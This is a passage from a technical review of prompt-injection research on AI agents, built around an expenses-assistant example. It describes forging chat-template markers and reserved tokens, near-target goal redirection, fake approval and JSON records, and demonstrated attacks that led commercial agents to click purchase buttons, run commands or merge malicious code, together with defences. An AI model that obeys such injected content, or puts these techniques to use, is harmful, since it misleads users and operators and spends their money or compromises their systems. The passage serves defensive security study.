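A model could score well on resisting tool content by refusing to do anything. To check for this, the researchers examined 10,000 successful responses and found that the model had fully completed the user's task in 79.0% and substantially completed it in another 16.8%.

### Hardening the system prompt

Operators often respond to override attempts by strengthening the wording of the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues call this hardening, and they wrote each conflict at three levels of strictness.

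| Level | When a user contests a system rule | Mean compliance | When tool content contests the user | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt states the rule | 78.3% | The prompt has no warning about tool results | 63.4% |
| 2 | It also tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule | 93.2% | It briefly says that tool results are untrusted | 69.3% |
| 3 | It also prescribes the exact refusal to give | 85.0% | It gives a detailed warning about prompt injection | 76.2% |

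Adding a sentence that anticipates override attempts raised compliance with system rules by 14.9 points. Scores fell at level 3, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass at that level, a model also had to give the prescribed refusal, and some models declined in their own words or did not decline at all. The lower scores therefore do not show that models broke the original rule more often.

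Warnings about tool results helped some models far more than others. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started with similar compliance rates, 31.0% and 31.6%. With the detailed warning, Grok 4.20 reached 88.9% and Nova 2 Lite reached 35.2%. Qwen 3 235B-A22B stayed at about 5% regardless of the prompt. An operator therefore has to test a warning on the model that will run the agent.

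### Position, role and label

A system rule normally comes first in the context, has the system role, and reads like a policy. When a model ignores the rule, any of these features could be responsible. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these features with WhoWins, a benchmark released in October 2026. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its position, its role, and whether a line of text named its source.

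In a typical scenario, the model has to write data while up to five sources each specify a different style for the field names: an operator policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first or where to save a file. A reply can follow only one of the instructions, so a program can identify which one it followed. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning on and off, which gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. The percentages below are shares of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

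When one message contained two conflicting instructions, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 configurations they followed the later one more often. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message can therefore show the opposite of how an agent behaves when it receives them separately.

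This matters for system override because the operator's rule comes at the start and the attacker's text arrives later, in a separate message. When the operator's line, sent first, conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 followed it 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank these roles, which probably helps, but the model families also differ in their chat formats. The gpt-oss models often took no action at all, and if those replies count as failures to follow the operator, their figures fall to 35% and 51%.

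These rates are much lower than the compliance rates in IH-Benchmark. One likely reason is that most WhoWins instructions are bare preferences, such as a naming style, and a model can reasonably read a later preference as an update to the earlier one. IH-Benchmark's system prompts state explicit prohibitions. The models also differ, and the Qwen 3 models in WhoWins have at most 14 billion parameters. The comparison suggests an operator should write a payment limit as a prohibition that later messages cannot change, rather than as a plain instruction.

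### When the system role did worse than a label

Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's line in two forms, both placed before the competing instruction. One had the real system role (or the developer role on gpt-oss, which serves the same purpose). The other was part of a user message, under the same heading naming its source.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real role did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This doesn't establish that the system role itself weakens a rule, because the chat formats of all three families put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message. A policy with the real role therefore sits beside those descriptions, while a policy in a user message comes after them. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, no configuration showed this drop, and on gpt-oss the real role raised the operator's success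 by 11 to 14 points.

Models followed the policy more often when it was moved to the end. Qwen 3 followed a system message 20 to 48 percentage points more often when it came after the competing line than when it came before, although even then it did so most of the time in only 3 of 10 configurations. gpt-oss followed a developer message sent last about 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message. An operator could repeat the £500 rule after each tool result, but the same preference for recent text helps an attacker whose document arrives last.

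In every configuration, the assistant mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of the replies where it chose between two instructions, based on a search for set phrases. A manager reading the assistant's messages would probably not learn that it had dropped a rule, and would have to compare its tool calls with the policy to find out.

WhoWins covers only open-weight models, and most of its instructions are one line long. When the researchers put instructions inside realistic documents, the rate at which gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction fell by another 15 to 30 points, while Qwen's rate rose in some cases and fell in others. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a particular product will behave.

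### Imitating the harness

IH-Benchmark included a mild form of counterfeit structure, in which formatting made the hostile instruction appear to lie outside the tool's data. The formatting imitated the edge of a data record rather than the markers a particular model was trained on. Mean compliance was 75.4% when the instruction followed the legitimate tool content without this formatting, and 69.6% with it.

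In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) imitated the markers themselves. Each model has its own chat template, a fixed format of markers and role names. They placed hostile instructions in tool results and wrapped them in the target model's template, so that one part looked like a system message and another like a user message. On AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking tasks, this raised the average attack success rate across six models from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

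The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% against gpt-oss-120b and from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4 Maverick. So a model that almost never follows a plain injection can still be highly vulnerable to a forged one. This agrees with the role-spoofing experiments of Edelman and colleagues, in which models trained against misleading content remained vulnerable to false structure.

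Chang and colleagues also forged whole conversations in which a user and an assistant gradually agreed to the harmful action. Each conversation arrived in one tool result, so the attacker still contributed only one piece of content. The average success rate on InjecAgent rose to 52.33%.

When an attack succeeded, the agent often failed to complete the user's own task. On AgentDojo, the Kimi K2 agent completed 71.5% of user tasks under plain injection and 35.0% under the forged version. An unexplained failure to complete a user's task can therefore be a sign of attack, though a weak one, because agents fail for many other reasons.

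Keeping a closed model's template private gave only partial protection. Templates borrowed from open-weight models raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to as much as 40.1%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best borrowed template reached 10.3%, compared with 8.2% for a plain injection. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures show that templates can transfer but don't measure how exposed current products are.

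Some defences only change the prompt, for example by warning the model, marking where untrusted data begins and ends, or repeating the user's request. On the two models tested, forged messages succeeded more often against these defences than plain injections did with no defence. Filters that delete exact template markers were also insufficient, because slightly altered markers still outperformed plain text.

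### Separating the characters from the token

A forged marker could work because of its characters or because of the token the model receives. The tokeniser, which converts text into tokens, can turn the same characters into one reserved token or several ordinary ones. Some hosted services reject marker text in a user's message. However, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, converted marker text inside a tool result into the real reserved token. A supplier could then insert a genuine marker by typing the right characters into an invoice.

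In the study, released in September 2026, Zhan and colleagues gave models exactly the same text in both encodings. Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, which might change the result by itself. As a control, they kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere until the prompt had the same number of tokens. They defined the effect of the reserved token as:

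Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, matched length) − ASR(ordinary tokens)

For GLM-4.5 on tests of directly harmful actions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71.1% with the reserved token and 11.1% without it, so the token accounted for 60 points. The extra length made almost no difference, since the control's ASR stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack's on every model.

| Model | Forged markers as reserved tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
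|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On three of the four models, using the reserved token instead of ordinary tokens with the same characters raised attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points across both kinds of attack in InjecAgent. On Qwen3-8B, the characters alone preserved most of the attack's success. Its reasoning seems to explain the difference. When Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off, the success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with ordinary tokens but rose slightly with reserved tokens. Qwen3-8B apparently needed reasoning to treat an imitation as a new message, but not to respond to the reserved token.

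The researchers suggest that models learn this response in training, where reserved tokens appear only at genuine message boundaries. In all three pairs they compared, the model trained to follow instructions favoured the reserved marker more than its base model did. Training a model to recognise real messages may therefore also make it more susceptible to a marker inserted by an attacker.

### What the standard fix leaves out

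Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and publishes software for running them, provides a tokeniser setting that converts reserved markers into ordinary tokens. The setting converts only markers that a model's configuration declares "special". Many configurations do not declare the markers around tool calls and tool results as special, so the setting does not convert them.

Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the site, which used 67 tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting left at least one marker of this type exposed. An attacker could use such markers against the expenses assistant to end the claim early and add a fake result from the approvals database. Forged tool results succeeded less often than forged system messages on every model tested, but the reserved tokens still raised their success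 rate by 9 to 20 points.

The two encodings also look identical in an ordinary log, because they produce the same text. An operator must also record the token numbers to know whether a marker reached the model as a reserved token.

### Controls on the server

In the simplest override, the attacker sends a real system message instead of imitating one. Promptfoo's *System Prompt Override Plugin*, a documentation page for a security testing tool, describes applications that pass a user's messages to the model without checking their roles. An employee could then bypass the chat window and send a request containing a system message that cancels the £500 limit. Because the message would be correctly formatted and have the system role, even a model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would accept the new rule.

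To prevent this, the server alone should assign roles, according to how each piece of text arrived. Text from an employee's browser gets the user role, text from a tool gets the tool role, and only the operator's stored configuration gets the system role. The server should reject and log any request in which the client supplies a system message. It should also keep its own copy of the conversation, because a client that can edit the history could insert a false tool result. These checks are ordinary software, so they work the same way with any model. They fail if the harness itself copies untrusted text into a system message.

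Promptfoo tests for the flaw by sending a system message that tells the model to begin every reply with a certain word, then checking whether it does. If it does, the flaw is present. If it doesn't, the server may still have accepted the message and the model may not have followed it, so the operator should also confirm that the server refused the request.

The remaining control is to neutralise reserved tokens in all untrusted text, including user messages, uploaded files, retrieved documents and tool results. Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that converts every marker in untrusted text into ordinary tokens, including the tool markers that the standard setting misses. It does this before the harness joins the text to the rest of the prompt. The text remains readable, so an employee can still ask about a document that discusses chat templates. The encoder left all 545 harmless AgentDojo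 tool results unchanged in one test, and the researchers found no significant loss in completed tasks.

Neutralising tokens ensures that an outsider's text contains no genuine markers, but the model may still treat an imitation as genuine. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence cut the success rate of the original forged message from 98.2% to 39.7%, but messages that used role names in plain words succeeded 51.6% of the time. Zhan and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who tried more than a hundred altered spellings of the markers. The best of these succeeded 92.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with the defence in place and 70.4% on GLM-4.5, close to the undefended rates of 98.0% and 72.0%.

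None of these controls affects a declared rule. A notice in plain English that the finance department has withdrawn the £500 limit contains no markers and reaches the model under the correct role. Whether the assistant pays the £4,800 depends on how the model weighs the notice against the operator's rule, unless the payment system itself checks for an approval.

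## Simulated agent tasks: goal redirection

An attacker can change what the assistant is trying to achieve without altering the £500 rule. The model infers its goal from the user's request and the rest of the context, because the harness has no separate field that fixes it. A sentence in a document can therefore shift the goal. The effect may take several tool calls to appear.

### From objective to tool call

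When an employee asks the assistant to check the £4,800 claim, the objective is to find out whether the company may pay it. If the claim includes a paragraph redefining the job as clearing the month's backlog, the work still concerns the same claim, but its purpose changes from checking it to settling it.

The new purpose changes which subtasks seem necessary. Finishing the job now seems to require a payment rather than a report. The approval lookup starts to look like a delay, so the model may skip it, or run it and treat the empty result as paperwork to complete later. Since the subtask is now to pay the claim, the model calls the payment tool instead of replying to the employee, and copies £4,800 and the bank details from the claim into the tool's arguments. If the model wrote a plan before acting, the later steps in that plan also lead to payment.

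This attack alters the original task. An attacker can also replace the task, for example by getting the assistant to email out the staff list instead of checking the claim. Or the attacker can add a second task, so that the assistant checks the claim and emails the list as well. Replacing the task leaves the user's job undone, which the user may notice. When a task is added, the user gets the expected answer and the only trace is an extra tool call. An altered task produces a result that resembles what the user wanted.

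Early research concentrated on attacks that replace a model's task with the attacker's. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) described "goal hijacking", in which a user's message makes a model abandon an application's task and print a phrase the attacker has chosen. Perez and Ribeiro tested the attack on 35 application prompts. Against the most vulnerable version of GPT-3, it succeeded 70.0% of the time when the phrase was harmless and 49.3% when the phrase called for violence.

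### How AgentDojo scores two tasks at once

Judging an agent requires checking what it did, rather than searching its output for a phrase. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with four sets of tasks, each with its own simulated environment. Each environment has a state, such as stored emails or transactions, and tools that read or change it. The state contains invented data, with placeholders for hostile text in places like the body of an email. In a test, the agent encounters the hostile text while working on a user's task.

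Each of the 97 user tasks comes with a small program that checks whether the agent completed it, and each attacker's task has its own program. If the user wants a bill paid and the attacker wants money sent to their account, one program checks for the correct payment and the other for the transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

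The results include three figures: benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible, but would also score zero on both utility measures.

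An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of the attacker's task. One travel attack required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can do the attacker's tasks when they arrive as ordinary user requests. Without that baseline, an agent too weak to carry out an attack could look secure.

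*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) extended this design to shopping, code repositories and everyday errands, with 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. All of them require the agent to revise its plan as it learns more, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. An agent that must replan based on what it reads has more opportunities to adopt an attacker's goal.

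### How NTBench builds near targets

Many of the attackers' tasks in AgentDojo have nothing to do with the user's. A model could refuse all of them and still accept a small, damaging change to the task it was given. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested for this with NTBench, a benchmark released in October 2026. They separate the target, which is the outcome an attacker wants, from the instruction that asks for it. In simplified notation, the near targets for a task are:

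{ y : d(y, y_ref) ≤ ε and y ∈ D }

Here y_ref is a legitimate answer or action, d measures how much another outcome y differs from it, ε is the largest difference that still counts as near, and D is the set of incorrect or harmful outcomes. In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The legitimate action is to schedule a payment of 50.0 for 1 April. Scheduling 51.0 or choosing 2 April is a near target, while changing the user's password is a distant one.

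The researchers built and ran the attacks in four steps:

1. They obtained a reference. For language tasks, a model answered the user's question from the clean document. For agent tasks, they took the next step from the benchmark's own solution.
2. A language model read the task, the context and the reference, then wrote instructions asking for something close to the reference with one substantive change.
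3. Automatic checks removed targets that were merely another acceptable answer. For agent tasks, the researchers also confirmed that a model told to follow the instruction could carry it out.
4. They placed each instruction in a document or tool result and looked for the requested change in the response or tool call. They didn't count a change that also appeared when there was no attack.

One track contains incorrect targets, such as an answer that names only one of the two hormones listed in a document. The other contains harmful targets, such as deleting a code repository that the user wanted to mark as a favourite. The tracks can overlap and can be hard to tell apart. In the banking example, the wrong date is an incorrect target and the extra 1.0 is a harmful one.

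The ten language datasets provided 1,399 samples of question answering, information extraction, summarisation and code completion. As a baseline, Gong and colleagues used fixed targets from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation platform whose injected tasks tell the model to add phishing links, promote products, or falsely report that the user has lost access or that a system has failed. The agent tests used the attacker tasks included in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The researchers made three attempts per track on each sample and three for the baseline. They fixed the instructions in advance, used the same ones for every model and added no persuasive text around them.

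### What seven models did

The table gives the share of language samples on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed targets | Near, incorrect | Near, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
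| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Incorrect targets raised attack success by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points over the fixed targets, and harmful targets by 1.7 to 17.3 points. The number of attempts doesn't explain the first increase, because on every model a single attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at fixed targets. Meta-SecAlign-70B is the most telling case because its developers trained it specifically to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to injected ones, and its 3.2% attack success rate on fixed targets alone would have suggested that this training had nearly solved the problem.

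The increase was largest on some of the code tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol followed none of the fixed-target injections in the code-completion dataset, but at least one attempt succeeded on 56.6% of samples with incorrect targets and 49.5% of those with harmful targets. One harmful target switched off a setting that verifies secure connections, which a programmer could easily overlook.

The agent results show the same pattern.

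| Model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful | AgentDyn: fixed | AgentDyn: incorrect | AgentDyn: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
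| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |

These agent comparisons are less even than the language ones because near and fixed targets were scored differently. An attack with a near target counted as a success once the agent called the right tool with the right key arguments, whether or not the call took effect. An attack with a fixed target counted only if the environment had changed as the attacker wanted, which could take several steps. This difference may explain some of the gap.

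Three experts also audited 600 of the targets. They agreed that 91.3% of the incorrect language targets were errors and that 86.7% of the harmful ones were harmful. For agent tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 92.0%. The 8.7% of incorrect language targets that were invalid can't account for most of DeepSeek's results, since 27.1% of single attempts at incorrect language targets succeeded. They matter more for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt success rate of 3.7% is lower than the share of invalid targets.

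### Why obvious departures are easier to refuse

An unrelated request is a sign of an attack, because there is no reason for a document about hormones to include an instruction to log in to a website. A request for a small change to the answer is harder to spot because it can pass for a correction. The requested response is also close to what the model would have given anyway, which makes the model easier to redirect.

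To check the second point, Gong and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign to score how likely each target was as a response to the user's task and the clean document. They then measured how far each target's score fell below the legitimate answer's. Across three groups of language tasks, the median gap was 52.9% to 74.2% smaller for incorrect targets than for fixed ones, and 44.7% to 61.3% smaller for harmful targets. The near targets were therefore closer to what the model would have written anyway.

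However, the closeness of an attack's target to the correct response only weakly predicts whether that attack will succeed. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared the distance of 6,133 attack targets from the correct response with the likelihood that a defended model would produce them. The correlation was −0.22, so distance accounted for about 5% of the variation. Changing the training gave better evidence. Attacks on questions about research papers succeeded 7.0% of the time against a model trained further on near targets, compared with 45.0% against a model with Meta-SecAlign's training alone. This suggests that the weakness partly reflects which targets a model saw in training.

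How harmful a target looks also matters. Both of NTBench's tracks stay close to the user's task, but on language samples Claude Opus 5 followed incorrect targets 19.2% of the time and harmful ones 4.1%, slightly above its 2.4% for fixed targets. On one question-answering dataset, it followed harmful near targets less often than fixed ones. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, the harmless phrases also succeeded more often than the violent one. Part of the gap between NTBench's incorrect and harmful targets may therefore arise because phishing links look more dangerous than a wrong date.

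Familiarity is another possible cause. The fixed targets for language tasks came from a benchmark that had been public since April 2026, while the near targets were new. The language comparison didn't include newly written distant targets, so it can't separate the effect of novelty from that of distance.

Models also sometimes follow injected tasks that obviously depart from the user's request. Geng and colleagues found that PIArena's injected tasks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro on one question-answering dataset. On the same dataset in NTBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each followed fixed targets on 0.5% of samples. The newer NTBench tests put the document in a tool result and included a warning that tool data was untrusted, whereas PIArena joined the document to the user's instruction. The models also differed, so the drop has at least two possible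 causes.

Defences that look for a change of task do badly when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. *SecInfer* (2025) describes a defence that lowered attack success only from 90% to 79% when the user and the attacker both wanted a review's sentiment classified. In such cases the attacker may not need an instruction, since false or slanted content can change the answer without changing the goal.

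An injected instruction that is unrelated to the user's task may be easier for a model to refuse, but it isn't reliably easier for a separate detector to recognise. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), injections that asked for unrelated but harmless tasks were the hardest kind to detect. One detector caught 93% of them, the next best caught 39%, and all the others caught 20% or less.

### What a real attacker would know

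NTBench's generator was given the user's request, the relevant context and a correct response, and for agent tasks it was also given the next legitimate tool call. An attacker who posts a hotel review doesn't know what a future reader will ask an agent to do. A supplier who sends a malicious invoice knows more, because the likely request is to process the invoice and the supplier knows the correct total. The results therefore apply most directly to routine, predictable work.

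Gong and colleagues asked the generator to stay close to the reference but did not enforce a value of ε, so NTBench can't be used to measure how attack success changes as targets get further from the reference. The attacker's aim also varies from task to task. An attacker who wants £4,800 gains little from adding £1 to someone else's subscription, and the researchers did not test whether near targets help an attacker achieve an aim chosen in advance.

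The environments are also simplified. Li and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for placing hostile text in the main body of a website with a supposedly honest owner, and they confined their own website attacks to advertising banners. They also told their test agents not to ask for confirmation, because the agents often paused to do so. In a real company, that pause would give an employee a chance to notice the wrong amount, so simulated success rates are a poor estimate of how often companies would lose money.

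### Actions the request does not require

A defender can look for proposed actions that the user's request does not require, such as a password change when the user asked for a recurring payment. This test does not depend on recognising the hostile text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Task Shield, a defence that requires each tool call to match the user's stated goal.

The test needs a request specific enough to compare with. If a manager tells the expenses assistant to "deal with this month's claims", both a payment and a refusal could fit. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state the action and all its details, some leave details such as the amount to a file, and some leave the action itself open, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With a standard attack and no defence,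 GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's task in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups.

Legitimate work also includes steps the user didn't ask for. Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. The user asked only for a purchase, but the agent can't complete it without logging in. A check that strictly compared each step with the wording of the request would block the login.

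Comparing tools alone isn't enough either. In 17% of AgentDojo's attack cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. NTBench's near targets are harder to catch because the recipient and purpose can also match the user's request. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a valid claim for £430, and a line in the claim gets it to pay £480 instead. The payment still goes to the right employee, and both amounts are below £500, so the approval rule doesn't apply.

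A checker has to know the correct amount to catch the extra £50. In the Spotify example, the user never stated the amount, so the agent had to find it in the transaction history, where the attacker had put text in the subject line of another transfer. A checker could take the figure from the amount fields of earlier Spotify payments and ignore the subject lines. For the expenses claim, it could add up the receipts, but that works only if the attacker didn't also supply the receipts.

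## Demonstrations on real products: context poisoning

An agent can pursue the right goal and follow its operator's rules but still do the wrong thing because it is working from false information. In context poisoning, the attacker supplies that information. The attacker doesn't have to give an order, because the user's request and the operator's rules already determine what the agent should do if the information is true.

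*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a case much like the expenses claim. An email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An honest employee could write the same sentence. The agent should pay only if the department head really did approve the refund, and nobody can tell that from the email.

Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely distinguish emails claiming that the assistant already had authority to act from emails making a neutral request. On 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in that clause, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

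The false claims of authority had little effect of their own in this test. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, even though the user had asked only for a summary.

### Tracing the false approval

In the direct form of context poisoning, the user asserts that a step is already complete. The employee who submits the £4,800 claim might type that the manager approved it this morning and only the payment remains. If the assistant accepts this, it skips the approval lookup and calls the payment tool. The amount, payee and bank details in that call are all correct, so the only visible sign of the attack is the missing lookup.

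*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), by a researcher at the cloud and security company Akamai, describes a similar attack on a fictional AI travel agent. The agent's rules require a record of successful payment before it issues a ticket, but it checks for that record in the conversation, where the user can add text. An attacker makes the agent treat the payment as complete, and it issues the ticket. The example explains the mechanism, but because the agent is fictional, it can't show how often the attack would work.

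In the indirect form, outside content imitates a record that the agent trusts. The attacker could format part of an attachment to look like a result from the approvals database, with a claim number, a manager's name and a date. The model may then treat the lookup as already done. If it runs the lookup anyway, its context contains one result with an approval and one without, and it has to choose which to use.

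### Trusted and untrusted data

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied the indirect form and tested it on commercial products. They divide the data an agent reads into two kinds. Trusted data is what a tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender field of an email, the identifier of a button on a web page, or the record of which tool the agent called. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can control, such as the body of an email or a product review.

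A single tool result usually contains both data from the system and content from a user. When the expenses assistant opens a claim, the expenses system supplies the claim number and the name on the employee's account, and the employee supplies the description and attachments. Choi and colleagues assume that the tools and services are honest and that the attacker can only write content the agent will later read. They also assume the attacker knows how the agent formats its data.

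They write I for the instructions, D_T for the trusted data, D_U for the untrusted data and D_A for the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that one text is embedded in another. A successful instruction injection satisfies:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

A successful data injection satisfies:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because both attacks place the hostile text inside untrusted data. Each right-hand side shows the input that would have produced nearly the same behaviour. With instruction injection, the model behaves as if the operator or user had written the attacker's text. With data injection, it behaves as if a trusted tool had produced that text, and it continues with the user's task because I has not changed. A defence that keeps D_A out of I completely can still let the model treat D_A as part of D_T.

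Context poisoning also includes simpler lies. An assistant might accept an employee's false note about an approval even though it correctly identifies the employee as the author. In data injection, the attacker also disguises where the information came from. This resembles role confusion, except that the assistant can mistake the source of text within a single, correctly labelled tool result.

### Why a model sees a boundary that a parser does not

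Tools usually return data in a format such as JSON, which uses punctuation to separate records and fields. A conventional program reads JSON with a parser, which recognises a boundary only where the punctuation exactly matches a fixed rule. Before a tool puts an outsider's text in a field, it alters any punctuation that the parser could read as a boundary. The parser then treats everything in the field as plain text, even if it looks like a record.

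A language model doesn't apply such a rule. It processes the field and the surrounding text as a single sequence of tokens and infers the structure from patterns it learned in training. If part of an email body looks enough like the start of another email, the model may treat it as a separate email, with a sender's name that the attacker chose.

The imitation can be inexact. Choi and colleagues tried five kinds of punctuation that a JSON parser would not accept as a boundary in that position, and each succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time against GPT-5.2. A filter that removed one kind would leave the attacker with the others. Whether the fake record was complete mattered more. Across the six models tested, complete records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that did not form a valid record.

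In these tests, the model answered simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events were in a calendar. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the planted information.

| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
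| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web column is the easier test because the web agents in the study did not alter boundary punctuation in page text, so the attacks could use the real characters. With imitations, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. The highest web results therefore reflect a gap in the harness as well as the model's loose reading of structure.

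### Attacks on shipping products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated data injection on real products. They tested four web agents, and the attack worked on three: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains a fake page element that leads the agent to click the purchase button, mistaking it for a link to more text.

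Researchers ran two attacks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer. In the other, a code submission included a counterfeit record of a check that the agent had never performed. The agent accepted the result and merged malicious code into the project. The second attack is the closest to a counterfeit approval lookup, because the agent skipped a safety step that the record showed as complete.

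Claude in Chrome and the coding agents asked for the user's permission first, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked to click something on the site without identifying the button. The coding agents explained their reasons, but those reasons were based on the false record, so the agents repeated the attacker's story in their own words.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes confirmation screens that ordinary software builds from the tool call. In its example, an agent emails a report to the user's boss and blind-copies an attacker's address. The agent's description leaves out the second recipient, but the screen lists both. A screen like this could have shown that the web agent was about to buy something. It would help less with the fake maintainer, because it would display the command accurately but would not reveal the lie about who had recommended it.

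OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports from Choi and colleagues, while Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of the paper. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that nobody had told the team of a released or planned fix (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026). The Hacker News found no public report of attackers using the method.

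The researchers chose the target, the user's request and the hostile content, so these demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work or how often anyone attempts them. Some attacks also needed preparation that many attackers would not manage. Some data formats were visible in open-source code or in the agent's output, but Choi and colleagues had to jailbreak the model to learn others, and a jailbreak isn't guaranteed to work.

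The click attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives each page element a random identifier. The other web agents numbered elements in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's identifier.

### Testing agent defences against data injection

To measure success rates for whole agents, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo's simulated tasks. They tested a GPT-5.2 agent on these and on 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections. The table shows how often data injection succeeded against each defence.

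| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
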